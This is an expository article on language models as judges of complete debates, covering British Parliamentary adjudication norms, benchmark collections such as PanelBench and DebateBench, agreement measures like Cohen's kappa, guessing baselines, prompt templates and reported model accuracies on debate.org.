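# Language models as judges of complete debates

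## How debates are judged and what a model judge is asked to do

In competitive debating, speakers argue for and against a set statement, the motion, under rules about who speaks when and for how long. An adjudicator is a person trained to decide who won, alone or on a panel. Since about 2023, researchers have tried language models in this role. A model judge is a language model prompted to decide a debate or score its speeches, usually from a full written transcript. Whether its decisions can replace an adjudicator's depends on what adjudicators do, and their job is narrower than picking the side they agree with.

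### Two formats

In a one-against-one debate, one debater supports the motion and the other opposes it, and they are usually called Pro and Con. They take turns speaking for an agreed number of rounds. Each presents a case in the opening round, then attacks the other's case and repairs their own in later rounds. Written debates on the website DebateArt follow this pattern, and the 100 that *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) collected there ranged from four to ten speeches. Other members of the site then vote, comparing the two debaters on argument, sources, legibility and conduct. Voters must explain their votes, and moderators supervise the voting. The last speech goes unanswered, which may lead a judge to favour the debater who gave it.

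The British Parliamentary format is more crowded. It is the format of the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC), and it puts four teams of two in one room, two on each side of the motion. Adjudicators rank all four, so a team competes with the team on its own side as well as with the two opposite. Each of the eight speakers gives one seven-minute speech, in this order:

| Speech | Team | Speaker | Task |
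|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening Government (OG) | Prime Minister | Defines the motion and opens the case for it |
| 2 | Opening Opposition (OO) | Opposition Leader | Rebuts OG and opens the case against |
| 3 | OG | Deputy Prime Minister | Answers OO, defends and usually adds to OG's case |
| 4 | OO | Deputy Opposition Leader | Answers OG, defends and usually adds to OO's case |
| 5 | Closing Government (CG) | Government Member | Brings further arguments for the motion, different from OG's but consistent with them |
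| 6 | Closing Opposition (CO) | Opposition Member | Does the same against the motion |
| 7 | CG | Government Whip | Sums up the debate for the government side |
| 8 | CO | Opposition Whip | Sums up for the opposition side, with no new arguments |

Between the first and sixth minutes of a speech, anyone on the opposite side may stand and offer a point of information, which is a comment or question of up to fifteen seconds. The speaker chooses whether to accept it. Under WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), every speaker should accept at least one, and ideally two. If a CO speaker keeps refusing OG and then accepts the first offer from CG, adjudicators can hold it against the speaker as a possible attempt to shut OG out.

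The tournament's draw determines each team's position, so debaters often defend views they do not hold. They learn the motion fifteen minutes before the start and prepare in pairs, without electronic help.

### The adjudicator's norms

WUDC first put its judging norms into a single manual for the 2015 championship in Malaysia, and the account below follows that text. WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021, and the adjudication team of the 2026 championship in Sofia produced the current edition. The basics seem to have survived the overhaul. debateUP's *Liga universitaria* (2025), a Spanish-language rulebook that builds on the overhauled version, also has four teams and seven-minute speeches, and includes a section on the same imaginary voter who is central to the 2015 manual.

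WUDC asks adjudicators to judge as an "ordinary intelligent voter" would. This voter reads newspapers often and in depth but knows no technical literature, has no view yet on the motion, comes from no particular country, and can follow a complicated argument once somebody explains it. Speakers don't need to explain that Syria is in the Middle East, but they do need to explain "Laffer curve", because most people don't know what it means. If they leave it unexplained, even an adjudicator who has studied economics is supposed to discount the term. The voter is also assumed to be rational, so an adjudicator may not credit irrational rabble-rousing on the grounds that an ordinary voter would have fallen for it.

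Adjudicators credit what the debaters said and how well others answered it. An argument that is not wildly implausible counts for something until another team rebuts it. If OG gives good reasons for a policy and everyone else ignores them, those reasons keep their full weight after the debate moves on, and WUDC adds that OG should very often beat the teams opposite. Adjudicators give no credit for the number of arguments or their cleverness in themselves. They also do not score style separately, so they give no credit for eloquence that supports no argument or for reasons they could not understand.

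Adjudicators rank teams by comparing them, which is awkward when two teams have little chance to engage with each other. OG finishes both its speeches before CO begins, so it can reply to CO only through points of information. The adjudicator then has to ask whether CO dealt with what OG had already said, whether CO accepted OG's points of information, and, as a last resort, how well CO's arguments would have stood up to a reply that OG had no chance to make. WUDC allows this last step reluctantly, because it has the adjudicator do some of the debaters' work.

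Judges should leave out their own opinions about what makes a policy good, as well as their opinions about the motion. WUDC warns adjudicators against assuming that the best consequences decide the matter when no team has argued for that and some team has argued against it. If the motion is that the House would invade North Korea, and the opposition shows that war is always wrong whatever its benefits, then the government's list of benefits loses most of its force until a government speaker explains why benefits should matter. Teams hardly ever prove a moral standard beyond doubt, so WUDC advises adjudicators to give such arguments less weight but keep them in the comparison.

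### Notes, panels and ballots

Adjudicators cannot judge a complete debate from memory, so they take notes speech by speech. They commonly use a sheet with one column for each speech and write each reply beside the argument it answers. Debaters call these notes the flow. An empty space in a row shows that nobody addressed the argument. *Judge Training*, which the World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC) published from its 2023 briefing, tells judges to judge as the ordinary intelligent voter and set aside personal opinion. It also asks them to track arguments, responses and points of information, to be able to summarise the debate fairly before evaluating it, and not to construct ideas that the debaters failed to explain.

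Judging panels differ in when they discuss a debate. In the World Schools format, each judge fills in a ballot alone before the chair leads a discussion, according to a briefing by the National Speech & Debate Association. British Parliamentary panels deliberate first and try to agree on a ranking, and vote if they cannot. A single agreed ranking may therefore leave out a good deal of disagreement that separate ballots would record.

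The judges' disagreement is on record for the final of the 2023 National Debate Tournament, a contest for American universities with two teams in each debate. Wake Forest beat Michigan by four ballots to one. Graziano, who voted for Wake Forest, published his reasons in the National Debate Tournament's *2023 NDT Final Round Ballots* (2023), and they show him working through a flow. Michigan had defended a policy plan. Wake Forest answered that Black participation in college debate was dying, that judges' ballots affect it, and that the panel should side with what Wake Forest called the Black Chorus, roughly the community and tradition of Black debaters.

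Graziano was not sure that Michigan was really refusing the Chorus, but Wake Forest had told him so several times and Michigan had done little to contest it. On whether ballots change anything, he found that Michigan's defence had lowered the risk without removing it. He wrote that it seemed "untrue and incredibly unlikely" that Michigan was to blame for the decline, but Michigan had not argued this enough or given him enough evidence that participation was holding up. Michigan's last argument was that a judge could vote for both its plan and the Chorus. Graziano could not work out how such a vote would differ from leaving things as they were, and he voted for Wake Forest.

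Graziano's ballot is a good example of a judge crediting claims he doubts because the other side did not refute them. It is a weaker example of keeping to the debate, because in deciding whether ballots matter he also drew on hostile comments he had seen under debate videos on YouTube. American college debating does not follow WUDC's rules, and an outsider cannot tell whether the comments changed his decision. Still, human verdicts do include outside knowledge of this kind, and they also differ between judges, as a fifth judge heard the same speeches and voted for Michigan.

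What a judge owes at the end depends on the contest:

- **A winner.** In a debate between two sides this may be the whole verdict, and some contests rule out ties. In British Parliamentary knockout rounds before the final, two of the four teams go through, and they may have been opponents. Of the 22 debates of this kind that Liang and colleagues collected, 16 had two winners.
- **A ranking.** In the preliminary rounds of a British Parliamentary tournament the adjudicators place the teams from first to fourth, for three, two, one and no points.
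- **Speaker scores.** Each speech gets a mark, from 50 to 100 in British Parliamentary debating. Totals of these marks separate teams that are level on points.
- **Reasons.** Adjudicators explain the result to the debaters, and in some contests they write the explanation on the ballot. Graziano wrote both a paragraph for the tournament's records and an essay of several pages.

Scores and winners have to agree, but contests differ over which is decided first. Under the Reagan Foundation's rules for a 2026 contest, judges fill in a rubric, and the debater with the higher score wins. The National Speech & Debate Association also requires the higher total to win, but in its briefing it tells judges to revise their scores if the totals contradict their view of the debate. A speaker's score then depends partly on the verdict. Asking a model to score the speeches and then adding up the marks reverses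 this order, because the verdict then depends on the scores.

### Why the job is hard for a model

The 22 British Parliamentary debates in Liang and colleagues' collection averaged about 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words), against about 4,300 for the debates from DebateArt. The early 2024 version of ChatGPT they used could take in 16,385 tokens at once, too few for their longest debate, which had 17,089. Limits were already rising, and *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) lists 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo and 200,000 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tiwari, Seth and colleagues used the extra room to give their model judges more than 18,000 tokens of instructions adapted from the WUDC manual.

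They put the average input at 32,000 tokens. If that figure includes the instructions, about 14,000 tokens are left for the debate, which fits Liang and colleagues' count well. Tiwari and colleagues' totals for the whole collection work out at about 41,000 tokens a debate, but every speaker would have to talk at nearly 500 words a minute to reach that, so the 14,000 figure is more believable.

A transcript that fits into a model may still be hard to judge, because arguments develop across speeches. In an example that WUDC uses, the motion is that assassination is a legitimate tool of foreign policy. In the second speech, the Opposition Leader argues that assassination breaches international law. In the third, the Deputy Prime Minister accepts this but argues that illegal acts can still be legitimate. After that, more detail about the illegality doesn't help the opposition, which has to show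 why illegality matters. If CO then spends the sixth speech on a careful account of treaty law, the speech looks strong on its own. A judge has to connect it with the third speech to see that it proves a point no one disputes.

The ordinary intelligent voter is an odd role for a language model, too. Training on much of the written record exposes a model to the Laffer curve many times, and the model can fill in the missing steps of a half-made argument without showing that it has done so. The norm requires it not to use such knowledge to complete a debater's argument. Tiwari and colleagues describe a panel that knows no facts beforehand, but this overstates the rule, since WUDC's voter knows what a keen newspaper reader knows. The line between that and specialist knowledge is vague even for people.

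Value judgements raise a similar difficulty. Motions are often about what a government ought to do, and the judge must take the standard of "ought" from the debate. A model that tends to judge by consequences, for example, would have to recognise that leaning and set it aside. debateUP lists deciding quickly and then looking for a justification as a habitual mistake. A model judge's written reasons could also be justifications found after the decision, and their fluency doesn't prove that they led to the verdict.

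A transcript leaves out some of what adjudicators in the room see and hear. WUDC counts tone as a legitimate part of persuasion where it conveys how much an outcome matters, and a transcript has no tone. Losing the speaker's accent may be a gain, since WUDC has to remind adjudicators that a strong accent is not bad style. An adjudicator in the room sees a team stand up repeatedly to offer points of information while the speaker waves it down, but a transcript made from audio will show the points the speaker took and, at best, scraps of the others. Without timestamps, a transcript also doesn't show which remarks came after seven minutes and fifteen seconds, which adjudicators must ignore.

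How researchers prepare the text can change the debate a little more. Tiwari and colleagues transcribed debate videos with speech-recognition software and had another language model, GPT-4o mini, correct the grammar and spelling. They kept the timestamps and checked the transcripts by hand. The corrections make the transcripts readable, but by the time the model judge reads the debate, they may have fixed a muddled sentence that hurt the speaker in the room.

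### Who debated better, and which side is right

A judge can ask who debated better or which side is right about the motion. These questions are easy to confuse, partly because WUDC tells adjudicators to listen as if a real policy were at stake and to see who persuades them.

The British Parliamentary format shows that ranking the teams must be separate from judging the motion. The opening and closing government teams (OG and CG) support the same motion, yet one can come first and the other last. If the ranking were a judgement on the motion, they would have to win or lose together. Adjudicators also don't search for the best case that anyone could make. If the opposition to invading North Korea is weak and the government's speakers are careful, the government teams should win, even if every adjudicator remains as opposed to the invasion as before.

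This affects what a model judge should be asked and how to interpret its answers. A prompt such as "which side is more convincing?" lets the model decide either which side is right or which side debated better. In the 2023 final, a model might have voted for Michigan because Michigan was plainly not to blame for a nationwide decline. Graziano agreed that it was not to blame but voted against it because it had not made the case. Conversely, a model that agreed with adjudicators in every debate would have shown that it can tell good debating from bad, but not that it knows which policies are good.

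## Choosing human verdicts to compare with and measuring agreement

To test a model judge, researchers give it debates that people have already decided and compare its verdicts with theirs. The human verdicts, called reference verdicts, may come from tournament panels, members of a debating website or audiences. These groups differ in their training, in the question they answered and in how much their members disagree with one another. Matching one group 70% of the time can therefore be a better result than matching another 80% of the time.

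### Who gave the verdict

Tournament panels apply the norms of the championship manual and discuss each debate before deciding it. Liang and colleagues used panel decisions for BP-Competition, one of the two collections in their benchmark, PanelBench. They took recordings from the quarter-finals onwards at the world championships of 2020 to 2023, and at European and North American championships of about the same years. They transcribed the audio with the speech-recognition program Whisper and checked the transcripts by hand. After dropping incomplete transcripts, they had 22 debates.

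The published result of a knockout debate lists the teams that went through, but gives no ranking or speaker scores. In 16 of the 22 debates, two teams went through and the result doesn't show which was better, so Liang and colleagues count a model as right if it names either. All the teams were good enough to reach the knockout rounds, so these debates may have been closer than most.

Panels in the preliminary rounds record more, because they rank all four teams and score every speech. Tiwari and colleagues built DebateBench from 32 such debates, or 256 speeches. Seven come from the world championships in Belgrade and Panama, five from a European round robin at Natolin, and most of the rest from open tournaments such as the LSE Open. Each debate needed a public video with eight intelligible speeches, and published results that included both the ranking and the scores. The collection therefore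 represents debates that somebody chose to film and publish.

Its published word counts also contradict one another. Tiwari and colleagues report a total of 884,395 words and an average of 11,904 words per speech. That average would make the total more than three times as large and require speakers to talk at 1,700 words a minute. About 14,000 tokens per debate is still the most plausible estimate.

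The other half of PanelBench, DebateArt, relies on community votes. Its voters read the same text as the model, so they don't see or hear anything that a transcript would leave out. Liang and colleagues kept 100 debates after removing those with forfeited rounds, no valid votes, very short speeches or a different voting system. They also removed some very long debates so that the rest would fit in the context windows of the models they tested.

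DebateArt has a verdict for each dimension as well as an overall winner. Liang and colleagues merged the votes on legibility and conduct into one dimension, language, and weighted argument at 3 and sources and language at 2 each. Con won 56 of the debates overall and Pro won 37, with seven ties. The sources vote was tied in 67 debates and the language vote in 66, so the argument vote usually settles the result. Some debates have very few voters. In two that Liang and colleagues print as examples, the argument votes were 2–0 and 3–2, and a single voter could have reversed the verdict in the second.

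Audience votes are much more plentiful. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) starts with 77,655 debates from the website debate.org. It keeps those of three to five rounds, without forfeits, in which one side led by more than two votes on who made the more convincing arguments. These debates average about 1,575 words, far shorter than a tournament debate. Three-round debates drew about ten votes each and longer ones about seven.

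The rule about margins removes the debates that divided the audience most, so any judge, human or model, will score better on the rest than on debates in general. Some voters may also have backed the side they already agreed with, which we can't tell from their votes alone.

Liu and colleagues drew two samples from this collection. One has 1,500 debates and was not balanced by outcome; Con won about 60% of them. The other has 1,300 debates, balanced so that each side wins half the time and speaks last half the time. They also repeated part of their work on 52 debates from IQ2, a series of public debates with an audience vote. These transcripts average more than 17,000 words.

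| Collection | Debates | Who decided | Typical length | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DebateArt | 100 | Site members, who explain their votes | 4,300 tokens | Winner or tie, overall and by dimension |
| BP-Competition | 22 | Panels in knockout rounds | 15,100 tokens | One or two winning teams |
| debate.org | 77,655, from which Liu and colleagues drew 1,500 and 1,300 | Site audience | 1,575 words | Votes for each side on four criteria |
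| DebateBench | 32 | Panels, almost all in preliminary rounds | Probably about 14,000 tokens | Ranking of four teams and eight speaker scores |

The debates and results in all four are public, so a recent model's training data may include some of them. Repeating these experiments on newer models would be more informative if they also included debates held after the model's training cutoff.

### How often human judges agree

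We can't expect a model to agree with adjudicators more often than they agree with each other. *Debate Judge Design based on LLM* (Nakae, Hachisu and colleagues, 2025) puts agreement among judges at the world championship at around 80% and treats this as the level a model judge should reach. Its only reference for the figure is the championship's home page, and it gives no data.

An analysis on the Monash debaters' website, *comparing experienced judges and lay judges*, has actual data from a smaller event, the 2014 HWS Round Robin, an invitational tournament at Hobart and William Smith Colleges in the United States. The tournament had 16 teams and 16 judges, 13 of whom had judged knockout rounds at a world championship. In each of the 20 preliminary debates, the judges wrote down a full ranking of the four teams before discussing it.

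A ranking of four teams contains six pairwise comparisons, such as OG against CO. On each comparison, three judges either agree or split two to one. The three judges did not agree on all six in any debate. The published measure adds two points for each split, so it runs from 0 to 12. The expert panels averaged 5.9, or about three splits out of six, so two judges from the same panel ranked the same team higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About 30% of the panels split on four or more comparisons.

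The 67% and the 80% may describe much the same behaviour. Nakae and colleagues define agreement as the size of the majority, so a two-to-one vote counts as 67%. Three judges choosing between two teams can never score lower than that, and three judges tossing coins would average 75%. The round-robin judges score about 84% on this definition. The championship figure of 80% may have been calculated the same way, though Nakae and colleagues don't say. If it was, it is believable but only a little better than chance. In any case, 80% looks too high as an estimate of how often two adjudicators agree.

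To test whether expertise matters, the round robin's organisers also recruited 40 staff, faculty and students with no experience of competitive debating, gave them half an hour of instruction, and had them judge the same debates in panels of three. Two of these lay judges agreed on which of two teams was better about 64% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for experts. After discussion, the rankings from lay and expert panels differed on at most one pair of teams in 44% of cases, and never on more than four pairs. Even so, two of the four finalists would have been different if the lay panels had decided.

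This mildly supports using audience verdicts, at least when the audience hears the whole debate and tries to set its opinions aside. We can't infer much from it about debate.org, where voters didn't get half an hour of instruction.

BP-Competition and DebateBench use the panel's final decision, and discussion changes judges' minds. Expert judges' own first rankings differed from their panel's final ranking on 1.8 of the six comparisons on average. Setting a ceiling for a model would require knowing how often two expert panels hearing the same debate reach the same ranking, but no debate in the round robin had two expert panels. Five debates had two lay panels, which gave identical rankings twice and differed on 0.8 comparisons on average. If expert panels are that consistent, a panel's decision is a steadier target than a single judge's, but five debates are too few to rely on.

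Agreement is higher for the short written debates. In Liu and colleagues' debate.org experiments, two of the researchers each judged 75 debates alone and matched the audience's winner in 77.3% and 78.7% of them. With 75 debates, these figures could easily be off by nine points, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often the two annotators agreed with each other. But the vote counts suggest that the figures are reasonable. If every voter picked a side, the average margin in three-round debates means that about 78% of voters chose the winner. The annotators therefore chose the audience's winner about as often as an ordinary voter did, on debates selected for having a clear winner.

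People agree less about the parts of a debate than about its result. For *Winning on the Merits* (2017), three annotators rated how strong each side was on each topic in 20 IQ2 debates, without seeing the outcomes. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three still found more strong topics on the winning sides than on the losing ones. A model that disagrees with one annotator about a single argument may therefore be no worse than the other annotators.

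### Measures of agreement

**Accuracy** is the share of debates in which the model's verdict matches the reference verdict. If a model picks the same winner as the human verdict in 14 of 20 debates, its accuracy is 70%. This figure is easy to understand but not very informative unless the reader also knows how accurate guessing would be.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement p_o and the agreement p_e that would arise by chance if each judge kept the same overall habits but chose at random:

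κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose adjudicators gave 60 of 100 debates to Con, a model gave 70 to Con, and the two agreed on 76. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.54, so kappa is (0.76 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.48. A model that always answered "Con" would agree with the adjudicators 60% of the time but have a kappa of zero. When the two outcomes are equally common, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so the 67% agreement between round-robin judges corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34.

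Kappa can be very low despite high agreement when nearly all debates end the same way. Suppose human judges pick Con in 95 debates out of 100, and the model also picks Pro in five, but not the same five. The model and the humans agree on 90 debates, but kappa is slightly below zero because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of model judges with deliberately lopsided test sets, leaves out kappa and uses raw agreement and two alternatives. PABAK, a kappa adjusted for lopsided outcomes, takes chance agreement to be 50% and would give 0.80 here. Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks as outcomes become more lopsided, and would give 0.89. The overall verdicts in the debate collections are much less uneven, so kappa is safe to use on them.

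In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited how much difference correcting for chance agreement makes for recent models. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 models from nine providers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, as judges of short answers. On MT-Bench, where human experts had compared pairs of chatbot answers, the models matched the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between raw agreement and kappa was smaller on two other benchmarks, averaging 24 points on one and 10 on the other.

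Norman and colleagues are right that raw agreement generally overstates how well a model judges, but chance doesn't seem to account for the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. They take chance agreement to be about one third, because the verdict can be either answer or a tie. By their formula, 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. This is probably because their raw agreement leaves out every pair that the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Models that rarely call a tie correctly would then look much worse on kappa. British Parliamentary debates have no ties and DebateArt has seven, so one shouldn't subtract the average MT-Bench gap of 39 points from a model's accuracy on debates.

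Other findings of the audit probably carry over better. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 models by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, so success on one collection of debates may not predict success on another. A judge that gives consistent verdicts can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time (Norman and colleagues measured 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but it favoured one position in the prompt by 19 percentage points over an even split. All 21 models showed very little preference for longer answers, though only with one wording of the question.

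The audit ends with a checklist, which asks researchers to:

- report kappa beside raw agreement
- present each pair of answers in both orders
- repeat every test at least three times
- use at least two benchmarks of different kinds
- check for a preference between positions whenever the repeated verdicts are nearly identical

Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it and tested no debates, so their exact numbers may not hold for a newer model reading eight speeches.

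**Rank correlation** applies when the verdict is a full ranking. Suppose a panel ranks the teams CG, OG, CO, OO and a model ranks them OG, CG, OO, CO. The two rankings agree on the order of four of the six pairs of teams and disagree on two. Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Spearman's rho is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a team's places in the two rankings and n is the number of teams. Each team is one place off, so rho is 0.6. Both measures are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, but the same pair of rankings can score poorly on one and decently on the other, so a paper that reports a "rank correlation" has to specify which it used.

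**Ranking error** adds up how many places each team is off. In the same example the total is 4, or 1.0 per team, and the worst possible total is 8. Tiwari and colleagues use this measure for teams and for speakers.

The round-robin data allow a rough comparison with humans. Two expert judges disagreed on the order of about two pairs of teams on average, as the two rankings above do. One ranking can be turned into the other by swapping neighbouring teams once for each such pair, and each swap moves two teams by one place. Two experts' rankings therefore differ by at most about 0.98 places per team on average. A model with an error of 1.0 does almost as well as one expert does against another if the experts' true figure is near that limit, but worse if it is well below.

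Liang and colleagues score verdicts on DebateArt with **root mean square error** (RMSE) because it leaves room for ties. They count Pro as 0, a tie as 0.5 and Con as 1. They square the difference between the model's verdict and the human one, average the squares over all debates, take the square root and multiply by 100, so a lower score is better. If the human verdicts on four debates are Con, Con, Pro and tie, and the model answers Con, Pro, Pro and Con, the differences are 0, 1, 0 and 0.5. The squares average 0.3125, and the error is 55.9. Because of the squaring, naming the wrong winner adds four times as much to the average as calling a tie where there was a winner.

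### What guessing would score

A guessing baseline is the score of a rule that ignores everything the debaters said. Some of the rules below use only a team's name or the speaking order, and they score surprisingly well.

| Collection | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BP-Competition | Pick a team at random | 43.2% accuracy |
| BP-Competition | Always name OO | 72.7% accuracy |
| DebateArt | Always answer "tie" | RMSE of 48.2 |
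| DebateArt | Always name Con | RMSE of 62.2 |
| debate.org, sample of 1,500 | Always name Con | About 60% accuracy |
| debate.org, 6,058 debates | Name the side that spoke last | 67.5% accuracy |
| debate.org, balanced sample | Either debate.org rule above | 50% accuracy |
| DebateBench, teams | Put the four teams in random order | Off by 1.25 places per team |
| DebateBench, speakers | Put the eight speeches in random order | Off by 2.6 places per speech |
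| DebateBench, scores | Always give 80 | Within 5 points about 94% of the time |

In BP-Competition, one of the four teams wins in six debates and two win in the other 16, so a random pick would be right in 9.5 of the 22 debates on average, or 43%. An accuracy of 45% is therefore barely better than guessing. The gap would seem much larger if the accuracy were compared with 25%, which is the chance rate only when every debate has one winner.

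Always naming OO does so well because OO won 16 of the 22 debates. Nobody could have known in advance that this rule would work. CO tended to do best and OG worst at the HWS Round Robin and the 2014 world championship, but CO won least often in BP-Competition. OO's success is probably an accident of a small collection, but a model that favours OO for some irrelevant reason would still benefit from it. Accuracy on these debates should therefore be reported with a count of how often the model named each team.

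On DebateArt, always answering "tie" gives an RMSE of 48.2, because it adds a squared error of 0.25 (on a 0–1 scale) in each of the 93 debates that had a winner and none in the other seven. A model that always picks a side must be right in 72 of those 93 debates, or 77%, to do better. The human annotators on debate.org, with 77% and 79%, would only just pass, and they were judging easier debates. A model with an RMSE close to 48 may therefore be making real judgements, with large errors when it picks the wrong side. Its accuracy on the debates with a winner would help to show whether it is. The same "tie" rule scores 47.2 on the argument dimension, but 28.7 on sources and 29.2 on language, where human voters mostly saw no difference. Errors on different dimensions can't be compared without these figures.

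In a British Parliamentary debate, which has four teams, a random guess at a team's rank is off by an average of 1.5 places for the teams that came first and last and one place for the two in the middle, or 1.25 places overall. The experts' figure of 0.98 or less is only slightly better, so a model has little room to show skill on this measure.

Speaker scores leave even less room to show skill if the test allows a wide margin of error. The scores in DebateBench average 80.25 with a standard deviation of 2.69, although the scale runs from 50 to 100. If they follow a roughly normal distribution, a judge who gives every speech 80 would be within five points of the panel about 94% of the time, whereas the models that Tiwari and colleagues tested did so about 70% of the time. The same judge would be within two points about 54% of the time. A test of scoring has to use a narrow margin or check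 whether the model ranks better speeches above worse ones, which a constant score can't do.

Small collections add further uncertainty. BP-Competition has 22 debates, so each is worth 4.5 percentage points of agreement. A judge who agrees with the panels half the time in the long run could score anywhere from 32% to 68% on 22 debates through ordinary chance. Liang and colleagues averaged three runs of each model, which reduces the effect of the model's own variation but not the uncertainty from having only 22 human verdicts.

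## Asking for the winner from the whole transcript at once

Before language models could judge a whole debate, researchers trained special-purpose programs to predict the winner. The program in *Winning on the Merits* combined estimates of how strong each side's topics were with features of each side's style. It picked the audience's winner in 74% of 118 Oxford-style debates, compared with 66% using style features alone. Li, Durmus and Cardie (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion*, ran two neural networks side by side, one on the text of a debate and one on a description of its argument structure. The text first went through BERT, an older language model that needs further training on labelled examples for each task. Adding the argument structure significantly improved the predictions (p = 0.004 over ten runs). Sen and colleagues (2021) used video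 of 716 speeches by 140 college debaters, with each speech scored by experienced judges. Their model did best when it used faces, voices and words together. Programs like these need to beat crude rules such as picking whoever spoke last, which is right in 67.5% of debates on debate.org.

A language model needs no special training to judge a debate this way. The researcher puts the transcript and some instructions into one prompt and asks who won. More elaborate methods are worth the trouble only if they beat this one. Liang and colleagues used it as the baseline on PanelBench, where going through the speeches one at a time did better.

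### What goes into the prompt

Two experiments have published their one-prompt templates, and they differ in almost everything except the order, since both put the question after the debate.

| Part of the prompt | Liu and colleagues, for debate.org | Tiwari and colleagues, for DebateBench |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A debate evaluator | An experienced debate judge |
| Rules | None | A judging manual of 15,361 words |
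| Transcript | Every speech, under a label for its speaker | All eight speeches in one text |
| Question | Which participant is the winner | How the four teams rank |
| Form of the answer | The winner's label and nothing else | Four lines, first to fourth, with no explanation |

Liu and colleagues' template doesn't include the motion, so the model has to work out from the speeches what the debate is about. In preliminary tests, they also tried defining "winning". The definition made no significant difference, so they dropped it, guessing that it was close to the word's ordinary meaning.

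A full manual is easier to justify in British Parliamentary debating, because a reader could not guess some of the rules from the speeches, such as the rule that Closing Government must add something new without contradicting Opening Government. But the manual in Tiwari and colleagues' prompt is longer than the debate itself, and they didn't test the models without it. It may have helped, or it may have made the debate harder to judge by surrounding it with so much other text.

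Whether the model gives reasons before its verdict probably matters more. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so reasons can influence the verdict only if they come before it. A 2023 model that must reply with a single letter cannot first compare the arguments in writing. Liu and colleagues wrote a second template that asks for a full explanation, followed by a last line with only the winner's label. They tried it in a small pilot with GPT-3.5 to see whether it would reduce bias, but it seemed to push the model towards Pro.

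Tiwari and colleagues forbade any explanation, so GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku had to rank the four teams without first writing out their reasoning. The ban had less effect on o1, which writes hidden reasoning before it answers. Most leading models now do the same when the user allows it, so a newer model may reason before answering a prompt written in 2023 to get only a verdict.

A prompt should allow ties only if the reference verdicts include them. Liu and colleagues forbid ties in their longer template and don't offer them in the shorter one, which is reasonable because every debate in their sample had a clear winner. On DebateArt, a few debates ended in ties, and either template would force an error on each of them. British Parliamentary teams can't tie, so a ranking prompt doesn't need the option.

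Small leftovers in a prompt can also distort a ranking. Tiwari and colleagues' ranking prompt includes an instruction to assign speaker scores using the manual, but the requested output is a ranking with no scores. The prompt's sample answer lists OG first, CG second, OO third and CO last, and an uncertain model could default to that order. Tiwari and colleagues don't report how often the models returned it. Shuffling the order in the sample would have removed this worry.

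The wording of the question determines what the verdict is about. Liu and colleagues ask who the winner is, while their reference verdicts come from votes on who made the more convincing arguments, but the two questions are close enough. The prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is further from adjudication. It gives each model on a jury a prior belief about the topic, tells it to use only that belief and the arguments in the debate, and asks which of two statements is correct. WUDC's ordinary intelligent voter has no such prior belief and doesn't vote on whether the motion is true, so answers to a prompt like this can't show whether a model judges debates as an adjudicator would.

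### Accuracy on debate.org

Liu and colleagues compared OpenAI's November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's open model LLaMA2-70B, with published results from two systems that use BERT. One is by Li, Durmus and Cardie, and the other, from 2022, models how debaters attack each other's arguments from round to round.

| Judge | Debates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 1,500 | 65.7% |
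| Rule: the last speaker wins | 6,058 | 67.5% |
| BERT with argument structure | Not given | 78.9% |
| BERT with attacks between rounds | 1,964 | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1,500 | 82.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1,500 | 86.2% |
| Human annotators | 75 | 77.3% and 78.7% |
| GPT-3.5, on the annotators' debates | 75 | 79.7% |
| GPT-4, on the annotators' debates | 75 | 84.0% |

GPT-4, with no training for the task, clearly beat the systems that researchers had trained on debates from the same site. GPT-3.5's lead of two points over the better BERT system is too small to mean much, because the two were tested on different samples. LLaMA2-70B did slightly worse than the last-speaker rule, so it was not useful as a judge here.

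The differences are easier to see after correcting for chance. If GPT-4 gave Con as many wins as the audience did, its accuracy corresponds to a kappa of about 0.71, compared with about 0.54 for the human annotators and about 0.27 for the last-speaker rule.

The accuracies in the table make the models look slightly better than they are. Liu and colleagues tried four pairs of labels for the two sides, and the table shows each model's best result. GPT-4 scored 86.2% with the labels 1 and −1, but 79.7% with Pro and Con. GPT-3.5 scored 82.0% with A and B, but 72.1% with 1 and −1. Choosing the labels on the same 1,500 debates used for scoring inflates the result slightly, and someone using a new model wouldn't know in advance which labels suit it. Both models also tend to favour whoever spoke last. The last speaker usually wins on this site, so this tendency would have raised their accuracy without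 any better judgement.

Liu and colleagues also asked the models to name the loser, which should be the same task. With the labels A and B, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 80.9%, but GPT-3.5's fell from 82.0% to 37.7%, worse than tossing a coin. GPT-3.5's weighted F1 score, which averages how well a judge identifies Pro's wins and Con's wins, was 24.7. Together, these two figures imply that GPT-3.5 called Con the loser in more than nine debates out of ten. Con's label was B in this test, so GPT-3.5 may simply have been answering "B". Since its accuracy depended so heavily on the wording, GPT-3.5 wasn't judging the debates very reliably under either question.

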